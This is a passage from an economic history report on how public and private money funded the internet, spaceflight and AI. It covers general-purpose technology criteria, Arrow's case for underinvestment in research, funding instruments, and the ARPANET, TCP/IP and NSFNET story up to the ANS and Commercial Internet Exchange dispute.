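# Public funding and private capital in the internet, the space programmes and AI

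## General-purpose technologies and the ways they are paid for

Governments paid for much of the early work on the internet, spaceflight and artificial intelligence (AI). The internet grew from a computer network that the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a research office of the US Defense Department, began in the late 1960s. The Soviet and American governments built the first space programmes. AI research also depended largely on government money until the end of the twentieth century. Companies and investors now pay for most of the work on the most capable AI systems, and they spend far more than any agency ever gave the field.

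The source of a technology's funding matters because the payer sets terms. A government agency can require a contractor to publish its designs or let the contractor keep them. An investor expects a return, which usually depends on the company keeping something to itself. These terms affect who owns the technology afterwards, how many firms compete to supply it and who may build on it. They matter most for the few technologies that a large part of the economy comes to depend on.

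### Three criteria, three technologies

In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that keeps improving over a long period, and that prompts inventions in the industries that use it. Electricity is a standard example. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors, and only later redesigned whole factories to take advantage of the motors.

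The internet easily meets the definition of a general-purpose technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists it beside steam engines, electricity and semiconductors. Its users have built their own inventions on it, including the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee devised at CERN, the European physics laboratory, using a network that others had built for other purposes.

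Spaceflight is harder to classify. Rockets only put loads into space, and their customers are governments and satellite operators. They have improved, and cheaper launches have encouraged people to design new kinds of satellite, so they partly meet the second and third criteria, but they fail the first, wide use. Satellites do better, since broadcasters, shipping lines, farmers and weather services all use them. The economist Vernon Ruttan made the same distinction in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), which listed six general-purpose technologies that American military spending had advanced. His entry for space covers communication and earth observation, but not rockets as such. Semiconductors are also on his list. Defence and defence-related buyers took almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales in 1960, and space agencies wanted the same small, light components for their spacecraft.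 Chips later spread to almost every industry.

Ruttan's list is based on judgement rather than measurement. A *Review article* in *The Economics of Peace and Security Journal* called the research behind his book too casual for the conclusions he drew from it. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, offer a more careful definition based on technical characteristics. It leaves out effects on economic growth, and they accept that some marginal cases will stay uncertain. Under this definition, the technologies of spaceflight are best assessed separately. Satellites and chips qualify, or nearly do, while the rocket is a specialised machine that helped in the development of both. A benefit that economists trace to chips is therefore weak evidence for the value of going to the Moon.

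*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) against each of the criteria. Its evidence on use varies widely depending on who was surveyed. The US Census Bureau, which samples firms of all sizes, found that about 17 per cent used some form of AI in March 2026. The consultancy McKinsey, whose respondents come disproportionately from large companies, reported 88 per cent in November 2025. Half of American workers told the pollster Gallup in late 2025 that they had used AI at work, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

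There is strong evidence that AI continues to improve. Through 2024 the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. Hardware also got cheaper. A $349 graphics chip delivered 0.3 trillion calculations per second in 2007, and a $299 chip delivered 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a trillion calculations per second fell from about $1,160 to about $20.

The least settled of the three criteria is whether AI leads to inventions in the industries that use it. Baily and colleagues point to coding assistants, software agents that handle medical paperwork, and robots that take instructions from AI models. But earlier kinds of AI spread mostly among firms that had been digital from their founding and had little to reorganise, and it remains open whether other firms will rebuild their work around the technology. Baily and colleagues conclude that the evidence is "suggestive",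 and an OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compared American industries by their exposure to AI and found that productivity in each group had stayed close to its earlier trend. This is weak evidence against AI being a general-purpose technology, because such effects come late. Engineers had the transistor and the basic design of the computer by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge that economists credit to information technology arrived some fifty years later.

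### Why firms underinvest in research

The third criterion also makes these technologies awkward to pay for. If much of an invention's value appears in other people's businesses, the inventor collects only part of it. Economists call the rest a spillover, a benefit of research that goes to people who did not pay for it. Richard Nelson made this argument for basic science in 1959, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, and Kenneth Arrow extended it to invention in general.

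In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treated research as the production of information and argued that a free market would invest too little in it. Research is risky because nobody can predict exactly what a project will find, and full insurance against failure would leave a researcher little reason to succeed. Information is also hard to own. Using it in a product reveals at least part of it, employees carry it to new jobs, and buyers cannot judge its value before seeing it, at which point they already have it for nothing. Finally, a discovery costs the same to make whether one firm uses it or a thousand do, so any price above the cost of passing it on excludes somebody who could have used it at no loss to anyone else. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose only use is as an input to further research.

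In a hypothetical case, a firm is considering a $10 million project with a one-in-five chance of success. Success would be worth $100 million. The firm could collect $30 million of that, and the rest would go to customers and rivals. The firm's expected return is a fifth of $30 million, or $6 million, so it declines. The expected return to everyone, including the firm, is $20 million, twice the cost. A $5 million public grant would make the project worthwhile for the firm, which would then spend $5 million of its own money for an expected return of $6 million.

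A strong patent could do the same without public money. Suppose it let the firm collect $60 million from a success, for an expected return of $12 million. The firm goes ahead, but it earns that money by charging a price that some users cannot pay, so the total benefit of success falls to, say, $80 million. The expected gain to society, after costs, is then $6 million instead of the $10 million it would have been if everyone could use the result freely. Arrow's less famous point was that the more fully a firm makes an invention its own property, the less use the world gets from it.

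Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, holds that public money for civilian research displaces private money and reduces the total. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, sets out his argument. Displacement is possible. In the example, a firm that could already collect $60 million would take the grant and do what it had already planned. So the case for public money is strongest where private returns are distant or hard to collect, and it has to be made project by project.

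Firms can also spend too much on research and development. The economics chapter of the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of how the US government supported computing, describes how this happens. A company may redesign a whole product to take a rival's customers with a slightly better one. Several may chase the same large prize, each ignoring how its entry lowers the others' chances. Or they may race because finishing six months earlier is worth a great deal to the winner, even if the public would hardly notice the delay. The council still judged that, on balance, markets invest too little in new knowledge.

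Arrow observed that, without legal protection, the owner of information can keep a secure monopoly over it only by using it and not selling it. A company that runs an AI model on its own machines and charges for the answers does more or less this, since customers never receive the model itself. Such a company can collect much more of the value of its work than a firm that publishes a theorem or a protocol. The spillover argument therefore implies that investors will neglect the open research underneath the business, but not that they will neglect the business itself.

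Nelson later found the argument incomplete. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he admitted that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too neatly, as if researchers could assign odds to outcomes that nobody had imagined. The one-in-five chance above has the same fault. He also came to think it misleading to explain universities and public laboratories only as remedies for market failure. He argued that what should be public and what private depends on how the money reaches the people doing the work, and on what terms.

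### The funding instruments

Nearly all the money for the internet, spaceflight and AI has come through eight funding instruments. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though individual agreements vary.

| Instrument | How the money moves | Who bears the risk of failure | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | An agency supports research that the recipient has proposed | The agency | Usually the recipient |
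| Research contract | An agency pays for research that it has specified | The agency if it reimburses costs; the contractor if the price is fixed | Depends on the contract |
| Cooperative agreement | An agency funds a project and takes part in running it | The agency, along with any partners who put in money | Usually the recipient, on terms the agency negotiates |
| Procurement | A government buys a product, sometimes before anyone has invented it | The government under cost-plus terms; the supplier under a fixed price | The government owns the product; the supplier usually keeps the know-how |
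| Milestone payment | An agency pays a fixed sum when a company reaches an agreed goal | Mostly the company, which gets nothing for a missed goal | The company |
| Venture equity | Investors buy shares in a young company | The investors | The company, and through it the shareholders |
| Retained profits | A company spends its own earnings | Its existing shareholders | The company |
| Debt | A lender advances money that the company must repay with interest | Shareholders first, then the lender if the company cannot pay | The company, though the lender may have a claim on its assets |

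Since the US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and small businesses have been able to own the inventions they make with federal money, while the government keeps a free licence to use them.

The distinction between cost-plus and fixed-price contracts causes the most argument. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays whatever the work costs and adds a fee. Arrow treated this as a fixed-price contract combined with insurance against high costs. The insurance lets the government choose a supplier for its skill, whether or not the supplier could survive a failure, but it weakens the supplier's reason to economise. Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, described the effect in a comment published with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, companies competing for an Army Air Corps order built prototypes with their own money, and the losers did not get it back. By about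 1960, the Air Force was choosing between drawings, reimbursing nearly all costs and then dealing with a supplier that no longer had a rival. Developing a new aircraft or missile had come to cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, more than any aircraft company could risk. Hitch thought the new system was seriously inefficient, but he had no practical alternative to offer.

Government purchases can also finance products the government doesn't buy. Ruttan writes that Boeing doubted early sales of a jet airliner would cover the cost of developing it. Winning an Air Force contract for a jet tanker solved the financing problem for what became the 707.

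On the private side, equity suits uncertain research better than debt does. A shareholder who loses everything on nine companies can recover it on the tenth. A lender earns at most the agreed interest, and so prefers to finance assets such as data centres, which could be sold if the borrower failed, over experiments, which may leave nothing to sell. Retained profits are less suitable than equity but more suitable than debt. Arrow noted that a large corporation with many small projects in effect insures itself, which is one reason why rich firms can afford research that others cannot. Some writers hold that the state has nevertheless been the main risk-taker in innovation, but this depends on which of these forms of funding one counts.

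### Two yardsticks: competition and access

This report measures competition by how many rivals supply a given layer of a technology and how easily others can enter. A layer is one level of a system on which others are built, such as cables, protocols and websites, or chips, models and applications. Rivals have to be counted separately for each layer, since a hundred firms may sell applications that all run on one company's chips. Ease of entry matters as much as the number of rivals. Arrow defined monopoly by barriers to entry, and regarded a firm with a temporary lead as closer to competition when newcomers remained free to overtake it.

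He also showed why entry affects invention. If a monopolist earning $40 million a year could earn $55 million with a new process, the invention is worth only $15 million a year to it. To an outsider who could take over the market, it is worth the full $55 million. IBM's handling of the relational database, now the standard way of organising business records, fits this pattern. Its researchers originated the idea, but the company was slow to sell it because it competed with IBM's existing products. The US National Science Foundation then paid for a project at Berkeley that developed the technology further and spread the expertise. Yet the National Research Council, which gives this account, also found that the companies supporting the most fundamental research tended to be dominant ones, such as AT&T and IBM, and that both tied their research more closely to products as competition grew. More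 competition in a layer may therefore reduce private funding for basic research.

A funder's terms can directly affect how easily new firms enter an industry. Ruttan credits part of the early growth of the American semiconductor industry to "second sourcing", the military's practice of requiring an alternative supplier for the parts it bought, which spread knowledge and helped new firms to start.

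Access means who may use, inspect and build on a technology, and at what price. People often have some of these permissions without the others. Customers of a company that sells answers from an AI model may use the model but cannot inspect it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run or adapt it within its licence, though the developer may keep the training data secret. Anyone may use, inspect and build on the internet's protocols free of charge.

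A fair price depends on what is being sold. Arrow reasoned that knowledge should be priced at no more than the cost of passing it on. But one customer's use of a satellite channel or an hour of computing time leaves less for the next, so it makes sense to compare the price with the cost of supply. Nelson, who put particular weight on the right to build on existing work, argued that a patent on a finished product mainly raises its price, whereas a patent on something researchers need for their own work lets the owner decide who may attempt the next step. Licence fees for technical standards raise a similar difficulty, because they keep some users away and each user gains when others adopt the same standard.

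Openness and competition do not always go together. A government that runs the only satellite system of its kind may offer the signal to everyone free of charge, while ten companies that compete fiercely may all keep their designs secret.

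## ARPANET and TCP/IP, built under research contracts

The ARPANET began as an attempt to get more use out of expensive computers. By the mid-1960s ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, which also paid for much of the early research on AI, was funding computer centres across the United States. Each centre had to write or rewrite most of its own software. Robert Taylor, who became the office's director in 1966, proposed linking the machines so that researchers at one site could use the computers and programs at another. He recruited Larry Roberts from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to run the project.

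The office gave its managers a great deal of freedom. The National Science Foundation awarded grants to individual researchers, but ARPA's programme managers, mostly academics on two-year tours, defined projects themselves and then picked universities or companies to do them under contract. According to the National Research Council, many also gave the researchers intellectual direction. This freedom meant that a manager could get a good idea built quickly, but could also have wasted a good deal of money on a bad one.

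In July 1968 ARPA asked for bids to build the network's switching computers, called Interface Message Processors, or IMPs. Bidders had to design a network of nineteen IMPs but quote a price for only four, so that ARPA could find out whether the network worked before paying for the rest. ARPA received twelve proposals, but none from IBM or Control Data, two of the best-known computer makers. Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, won the contract. It started work on 2 January 1969 and installed the first IMP at the University of California, Los Angeles, that September. BBN had a research staff much like a university's, but as the Good Science Project points out, a firm could take on long construction jobs that did not suit an academic laboratory.

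*A History of the ARPANET* (1981), Bolt Beranek and Newman's own account, lists the network's objectives as learning how to connect computers and making research more productive by sharing them. ARPA also hoped that the armed services would adopt the technology. The National Research Council calls it a myth that the military wanted a network that could survive a nuclear attack. It traces this popular story to Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, who had studied attack-proof networks for the Air Force in the early 1960s. *Federal Research Investment and Innovation in Information Technology*, a recent article in Communications of the ACM, still repeats the story as an argument for federal research money.

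### What the network cost

Estimates of what ARPA spent on the ARPANET differ mainly in what they count. On a mailing list about internet history, Press (2009), in *Amount of funding from ARPA?*, gave $25 million. The figure came from a 1990 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Press could not recall how the study had reached it. Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's protocols, guessed $50 million to $70 million for 1969 to 1990, in a message quoted by Crocker (2009). Cerf (2009) then explained that this higher estimate also covered ARPA's work on radio and satellite networks and on the internet. Spread over the whole period, Cerf's estimate comes to roughly $3 million a year. Actual spending was less steady, because ARPA kept close to its planned budget for two years and then expanded the network well beyond the original plan.

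*ARPANET Management Study* (Baran, Caulkins and colleagues, 1974) includes an inventory, compiled for ARPA in September 1973, that puts BBN's development work at about $10 million. Running the control centre at BBN cost $50,000 a month, and an information centre at the Stanford Research Institute cost $43,000. One site that joined in February 1973 needed about $87,000 of equipment and programming, including $45,000 for the IMP, and then a little over $2,000 a month for lines, modems and maintenance.

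These are small sums for a defence project. Press lists SAGE, the Air Force's computerised air-defence system, at $8 billion, about 320 times his figure for the ARPANET. But the ARPANET figures leave out the computers that the network connected, and Baran and colleagues noted that ARPA had invested far more in those. The network was cheap partly because the government had already paid for the computers.

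### Did AT&T turn it down?

Accounts of this history usually present AT&T, the regulated monopoly that ran most of the American telephone system, as having missed its chance. Taylor remembered some engineers at its Bell Laboratories saying flatly in 1967 that packet switching would not work. Roberts recalled that AT&T declined an offer to take over the network in the early 1970s. Both accounts are later recollections by men who were on ARPA's side of the argument.

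AT&T was sceptical about packet switching but a willing supplier to the ARPANET. It leased ARPA most of the network's lines, and its long-distance division appointed one representative to coordinate the local telephone companies, an arrangement that Bolt Beranek and Newman credit with keeping the work unusually free of trouble. By the late 1970s AT&T had announced that it would offer its own packet-switching service.

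Refusing the ARPANET itself may have been sensible. Baran and his colleagues thought it was a poor business for anyone. It had no nodes in New York, Chicago or Texas, where commercial customers were, and its switching computers used ten-year-old technology.

### How packets cross networks with different owners

A telephone call keeps a circuit open even when nobody is speaking. This works for conversation, but computers send data in short bursts, so a circuit reserved for two machines would sit idle most of the time. Packet switching lets many users share each line by cutting their messages into small pieces that travel separately.

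On the ARPANET, an IMP accepted a message of up to about 8,000 bits from its attached computer, split it into packets of about 1,000 bits and put the destination's address on each. It also added a checksum, a number calculated from the packet's contents, and sent the packet along a telephone line to the next IMP. That IMP stored the packet, recalculated the checksum and, if the numbers matched, returned an acknowledgement and passed the packet on. The first IMP sent another copy if it received no acknowledgement. Each IMP kept a table of the quickest routes to the others and updated it with estimates from its neighbours, so traffic could flow around a broken line. The last IMP reassembled the message.

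Small packets also saved time. A line carrying 50,000 bits a second takes 0.16 seconds to send 8,000 bits. Suppose the message has to cross three lines, and each IMP must receive a whole unit before forwarding it. Sent in one piece, it takes 0.48 seconds. Sent as eight packets, it takes 0.2 seconds, because the first packet is already on the second line while the next is on the first. (This ignores addresses and the time spent inside the IMPs.)

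All this depended on every site using the same kind of switch under the same management. By 1973 ARPA was also paying for networks that sent packets by radio and by satellite, which had different speeds and error rates. Robert Kahn, who had moved from BBN to ARPA, worked with Cerf on a way to join the networks without rebuilding any of them. Their solution became the Transmission Control Protocol and the Internet Protocol, or TCP/IP.

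The Internet Protocol defines a common packet format and a common address format. When a computer on the radio network sends a file to one on the ARPANET, the radio network wraps each internet packet in its own format and carries it to a gateway, a computer connected to both networks. The gateway removes the wrapping, reads the internet address, and wraps the packet again in the ARPANET's format. Packets may get lost or arrive out of order. The Transmission Control Protocol, which runs only on the sending and receiving computers, numbers the data, puts it back in order, and withholds acknowledgement of anything missing so that the sender transmits it again.

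To join, a network therefore only has to carry packets as well as it can and connect to a gateway. Its owner can keep its equipment, prices and internal rules, and does not need to know how the other networks work. Nobody has to own the whole internet. The idea of leaving reliability to the computers at the ends owed a good deal to CYCLADES, a research network that Louis Pouzin was building for the French government.

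### How the protocols became open

ARPA hired BBN to connect the IMPs and left the sites to agree on how their own computers would communicate. In 1969 a loose group of researchers from those sites, led by Stephen Crocker, a graduate student at UCLA, began circulating proposals in numbered memos called Requests for Comments. ARPA had not started with a policy of creating an open standard, but because the project was unclassified, anyone who got hold of a memo could use it. The group finished its first general protocol, the Network Control Protocol, in December 1970.

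The software was public too, and several companies built private networks using listings of the ARPANET's programs. Anyone could copy the design, but some were better placed to use it than others. BBN arranged the financing for Telenet, the commercial packet network that used the design most directly, and Roberts became Telenet's president.

ARPA then paid groups at Stanford, BBN and University College London to write working versions of TCP/IP, and a group at MIT wrote one for personal computers. The most influential version came from the University of California at Berkeley, where ARPA funded an edition of Unix, Bell Laboratories' operating system, with networking built in. Universities adopted it quickly because researchers could read and change its source code and because it ran on relatively cheap machines. Several founders of the workstation maker Sun Microsystems came from the Berkeley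 group, and Sun's computers ran the same system. Computer science departments that bought machines for other reasons now got TCP/IP with them.

ARPA handed the running of ARPANET to the Defense Communications Agency in 1975. The Defense Department adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980, and the two agencies ordered every site to complete the switch from the old protocol by 1 January 1983. Some sites were slow, so during 1982 the managers briefly shut off the old protocol as a warning. They could enforce the change because no site could connect without their permission. A committee of equals would have found it hard to make everyone rewrite working software by the same day.

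The network's openness thus came from several decisions over fourteen years, and a different decision at any stage could have changed the outcome. The military kept the network, although Baran and colleagues had recommended in 1974 that ARPA transfer the service part of the network to a consortium of packet-switching companies, with common standards, a clearing house for payments between networks and free entry for newcomers. They warned that selling it to a single bidder might create a monopoly, and advised against using ARPA's money as venture capital for one firm.

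### IBM's and Digital's networks

Computer makers were selling their own networks in the same years. IBM introduced its Systems Network Architecture (SNA) in 1974, and Digital Equipment Corporation followed with DECnet. SNA was designed around a large IBM computer that controlled the terminals and smaller machines attached to it. This suited a bank with hundreds of branches, and IBM would service the whole network. DECnet let machines communicate more as equals. Digital published its specifications, so DECnet was not entirely closed, but Digital alone decided what went into it.

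A computer maker's own network worked badly for customers who had machines from several companies. Each maker had good reason to make its own machines work together best, because a customer who had built an office around one network would probably buy the next computer from the same company.

These networks were commercially viable. By the late 1980s SNA was bringing IBM several billion dollars a year, while the internet was still mostly a research network. The National Research Council thinks this success is one reason IBM took little interest in the internet. This fits Arrow's argument that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate because the innovation would replace profits it already earns.

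### Two public projects that went differently

Governments also backed the main rival to TCP/IP, so public money alone does not explain why TCP/IP prevailed. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols meant to let computers from different makers communicate. European governments supported it, as did much of the computer industry, which preferred a neutral standard to IBM's. From August 1990 the US government required federal agencies to specify OSI when they bought networks. Even the Defense Department planned to move from TCP/IP to OSI.

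OSI's process was formally open, with national delegations and votes. Andrew Russell, a historian of technology, describes in *OSI: The Internet That Wasn't* (2013) how that process slowed it down. Telephone administrations wanted reliable connections managed inside the network, which they would run. Many computer specialists wanted the network to carry simple packets and the computers at each end to handle reliability. The committees often settled such disputes by including both options, so two products could each follow the standard and still fail to work together. Readers usually had to pay for the OSI documents, while the Requests for Comments were free. By the time OSI products appeared, TCP/IP was already running on thousands of machines, and agencies found ways to keep buying it. The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

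The US government supported both TCP/IP and OSI, but in different ways. ARPA paid people to write and run software, and published what worked. With OSI, governments mostly supported the writing of specifications and then tried to create a market through procurement rules. Those rules were a weak instrument because OSI products were late and TCP/IP, a usable substitute, came free with the computer.

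France's Minitel succeeded for many years without an open design. From the early 1980s the state telephone administration gave households small terminals for free, at first in place of a printed telephone directory. The terminals connected over telephone lines to Transpac, the country's public packet network. Users could book trains, check bank accounts, shop and chat years before most people had heard of the internet. The administration charged them by the minute on their telephone bills and passed a share to the companies providing the services. At its peak Minitel had about nine million terminals and more than 20,000 services.

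In *Minitel* (2017), Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll argue that Minitel was not a simple case of state control. Private firms ran the services on their own computers, and the billing system gave them an income that early websites lacked. But the state controlled access, deciding who could offer services and at first allowing only press publishers to use the per-minute billing. Nobody could extend the system by attaching their own network, as they could with TCP/IP, so Minitel improved at the pace its owner chose. It lost ground to the web in the 1990s and closed in 2012.

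France had also paid for an alternative network, CYCLADES, but it lost its funding in the late 1970s, when the telephone administration was committed to Transpac. Its best ideas survived mainly in the American protocols.

### Why ARPA's network was open, and to whom

Historians disagree about how much credit ARPA's managers deserve. In *Transforming Computer Technology* (1996), Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill emphasise the small, technically expert staff of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office and its long commitments to a few research centres. Janet Abbate puts more weight on the researchers in *Inventing the Internet* (1999), arguing that the academics who dominated the design work brought their own habits to it, including informal authority and the free exchange of results. She calls the history "a tale of collaboration and conflict among a remarkable variety of players" (quoted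 in *Revisiting the Origins*, a chapter on the internet's early governance).

British and French researchers made important contributions to the internet. Donald Davies's group at Britain's National Physical Laboratory coined the term "packet" and had published a network design by 1967, and Pouzin's work in France shaped TCP/IP. In *Is the Internet a US Invention?* (2002), David Mowery and Timothy Simcoe attribute the American lead largely to the scale of federal funding, a large home market with many computers, and policies that kept the basic technology easy to obtain and build on.

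CYCLADES helps test these explanations. It too had capable managers, an academic culture and a design much like the one that won, and it ended when its sponsor stopped paying. That favours Mowery and Simcoe, at least on why the technology spread from America. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* allows that an internet might have come about without ARPA, since scientists in several countries were working on similar ideas. That seems likely for packet switching, but much less obvious for a protocol that no company or telephone administration controlled, because most organisations with money to build networks in the 1970s were one or the other.

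According to Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), ARPA could insist that the network's first users cooperate because it paid for both them and the network. The users got the service free and could experiment without justifying each use. This is how electronic mail, which hardly figured in the original plan, became the most popular application soon after Ray Tomlinson of BBN wrote the first program for it in 1972. The designers also managed without elaborate access controls, because the people connected mostly worked for the same sponsor and many of them knew each other. Engineers later had to add much of the internet's security to protocols designed for this small, trusted group.

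ARPA kept the number of ARPANET users small. Joining generally required an ARPA contract or an arrangement through another government agency. By 1974 computer centres wanted to sell spare time over the network and other groups wanted a cheap way to communicate across the country, but Baran and colleagues reported that ARPA had turned many of them down. As a research agency, it could not pay to connect everyone who asked. When the Defense Communications Agency took over the network in 1975, it limited use to government business and began charging the sponsoring agencies for upkeep. Private companies without government work, the public and most university computer science departments could not use the network, although the departments were free to read its specifications. The departments' demands for a connection eventually led the National Science Foundation to get involved.

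## NSFNET, a subsidised network handed to private carriers

In 1979 the United States had about 120 university computer science departments, but only 15 of the ARPANET's 61 sites were in these departments. The National Science Foundation responded by paying for CSNET, a cheaper network open to computer scientists in universities, government and industry. The foundation expected CSNET to become self-supporting, and it did, charging industrial laboratories $30,000 a year and universities $5,000 or less.

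The foundation's next network was meant to connect researchers to the five supercomputer centres it was setting up in the mid-1980s, since most of those who needed the centres worked somewhere else. The foundation first tried to extend the ARPANET, and in 1985 gave ARPA $4 million to connect forty colleges. The Defense Communications Agency, which was running the ARPANET by then, took until 1990 to finish, when ARPA was already closing the network down. Stephen Wolff, who led the foundation's networking division, recalled that some of the new nodes were installed and removed in the same week. The story appears in Frazer's *NSFNET*, the final report of Merit, the university consortium that ran the network the foundation built instead.

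### Three tiers

Dennis Jennings came from University College Dublin in 1985 to start the programme. He decided that the network should serve researchers in every field and use TCP/IP, which no computer maker owned. He also divided it into three tiers. The top tier was the backbone, a long-distance network that the foundation would pay for and that carried traffic between smaller networks. The second tier consisted of regional networks, which the foundation helped to start, and the third consisted of the networks that universities ran on their own campuses.

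A file going from a laboratory in Nebraska to one in Houston passed from the campus network to MIDnet, the regional network based in Lincoln. MIDnet sent it to the backbone, which carried it to SESQUINET, the Houston regional network, and SESQUINET delivered it to the receiving campus. Only the backbone needed a full map of the system's addresses. A regional network delivered whatever was addressed to its own members and passed everything else to the backbone.

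This kept the engineering simple and let the foundation start many networks at once without running them. But it also made each region depend on the backbone's operator to reach the others. *Pricing the Internet* (Perlman, 1995) traces much of the later trouble to that dependence.

### Why a cooperative agreement

The first backbone opened in 1986, carried 56,000 bits a second and was overloaded within a year. In June 1987 the foundation invited proposals for a faster one. According to Kesan and Shah's critical legal history of the handover, *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (2001), the foundation received six proposals and rejected three as technically inadequate. The other three asked for $40 million, $25 million and $14 million. The foundation chose the cheapest, although another had scored higher on technical merit. Under the winning proposal, Merit would manage the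 network, IBM would supply the computers and software, and MCI, a long-distance telephone company competing with AT&T, would supply the lines.

The foundation chose a cooperative agreement because a contract was only for government purchases, and a grant would have left it with little say in how Merit ran the network. Under the agreement, foundation staff met with the partners every two weeks and could approve changes informally. Hans-Werner Braun, Merit's chief engineer on the project, said that he could telephone Wolff with a proposal, hear "go ahead", and start work without paperwork.

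The companies had commercial reasons to join. IBM's large computers connected poorly to campus networks, most of which ran TCP/IP by 1986, and IBM wanted to learn the protocols. MCI knew voice traffic and wanted to learn about data. When Merit's engineers complained that half their packets were disappearing, MCI's staff tested the line by telephone standards and found nothing wrong.

The new backbone opened in July 1988, eight months after the award, and linked thirteen sites at 1.5 million bits a second. By the end of 1991 the partners had installed a replacement thirty times as fast, with sixteen sites. This second upgrade took twice as long as the first because nobody had yet built a data network at that speed.

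### What it cost

The foundation spent $57.9 million on the backbone over seven and a half years, about four times the original bid. The extra money paid for a faster network with more sites, and for running it two and a half years longer than planned. The State of Michigan added $5 million from an economic development fund.

The backbone served 217 networks in July 1988 and 50,766 in April 1995, of which 28,470 were in the United States. (Frazer elsewhere gives "over 170" for the first month.) The number doubled about every ten months for nearly seven years. The foundation's award averaged $7.7 million a year. The whole award comes to $1,140 for each network that had joined by the end, or about $2,030 counting only American networks. If spending was the same every year, the annual cost per network fell from about $36,000 in 1988 to $150 in 1995. These are rough measures, because a "network"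 could be one laboratory's machines or a large company's.

The companies' contributions are harder to establish. In the 1987 proposal, IBM pledged $10 million in equipment and services, and MCI offered $5 million in cheaper lines. With Michigan's money, the partners pledged $20 million against the foundation's $14 million. In 1990 IBM and MCI also backed a new company to run the backbone. Perlman puts that commitment at $10 million, while Frazer describes an initial $4 million and a further $1 million pledged by each. Even using the higher figure, the contributions with a stated value total about $30 million, roughly half of what the foundation finally spent.

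The new company nevertheless claimed to be putting in twice as much as the foundation. Gordon Cook, an independent reporter, checked its tax documents and found that it was contributing 4 per cent more than the government on the most generous reading, and making a profit from the backbone on a stricter one. IBM and MCI lent more staff and equipment than they had promised, but Frazer gives no value for that help. The partners clearly offered more than the foundation in 1987, but the evidence that they contributed more over the whole period is much weaker.

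The backbone was also a small part of total public spending. Kesan and Shah cite estimates that the foundation spent more than $200 million on its whole networking programme, and that state governments, state universities and other federal sources probably contributed more than $2 billion. That comes to about $77,000 for each American network. The foundation's grants to connect a campus expired after two years, and the university then paid $20,000 to $50,000 for a high-speed connection. The regional networks received too little to cover their costs, and Jane Caviness, who directed the programme from 1987 to 1990, visited each one and told its managers to find the rest themselves.

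### The acceptable use policy

The foundation's governing law directed it to support research and education, and it did not want to appear to compete with commercial carriers, so it limited the backbone to traffic that supported those two purposes. The rule depended on the purpose of the traffic, whoever sent it, so Lexis, a legal database, could use the backbone to serve law students but not Apple's legal department. Switches could not tell permitted traffic from prohibited traffic, so the foundation relied on its users' honesty, and people regularly broke the rule by sending personal email.

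The foundation made exceptions. In 1988 Vinton Cerf persuaded the government to let MCI's commercial email service connect for "experimental use", on the grounds that researchers could then write to more people. CompuServe and Sprint soon received similar permission.

The foundation encouraged regional networks to sign up businesses, whose fees would lower the cost for everybody, but those businesses could not send ordinary commercial traffic across the backbone. Ellen Hoffman of Merit gave the example of Ford, which wanted to join the Michigan network that already connected thirty universities and colleges. Merit could either let Ford use the existing lines or build a second network for it.

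Several people saw a business in building the second network. In 1989 two founders of NYSERNet, the New York regional network, started a company, PSI, because a non-profit could not raise venture capital. In early 1991 PSI agreed to exchange traffic with two other commercial carriers, UUNET and CERFnet. Their Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX) was a router in northern California, and each member ran its own line to it. Members paid a fixed fee and carried one another's traffic without metering it, and their traffic did not have to cross the government's backbone.

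Kesan and Shah write that the foundation knew its ban would encourage private backbones. Perlman sees the ban mainly as an obstacle to commercial growth. It probably had both effects. It gave the new carriers a market that the subsidised network could not serve, in an industry that had considered academic networking too risky as late as 1989. It also split the internet, so a business connected to a private backbone could not freely reach the universities, which had most of the users.

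### ANS against the Commercial Internet Exchange

In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI announced Advanced Network & Services (ANS), a non-profit company that would run the backbone as Merit's subcontractor. A week earlier, Wolff had agreed in a letter that ANS could also connect commercial users, but neither the foundation nor the partners announced this. ANS then treated the same lines and switches as two networks, a research network under the foundation's rules and a commercial network under its own rules. In 1991 it formed a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE, to sell the commercial service. Competitors learned of the permission only about a year after Wolff's letter, when one of them asked the foundation for the documents.

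In late 1991 CIX members asked ANS to connect to their exchange, but ANS refused the standard terms. It wanted businesses to pay a share of the backbone's average cost. Under one version of this plan, which it never put into effect, ANS would have counted each network's commercial traffic, charged more for it than for research traffic, and put the surplus into a fund for the regional networks.

ANS said this would stop public money from subsidising business and let business help pay for research. It also argued that free exchange would leave it without proper payment for its investment. Wolff told a congressional hearing in March 1992 that commercial carriers were using the foundation's backbone as a free route between their paying customers.

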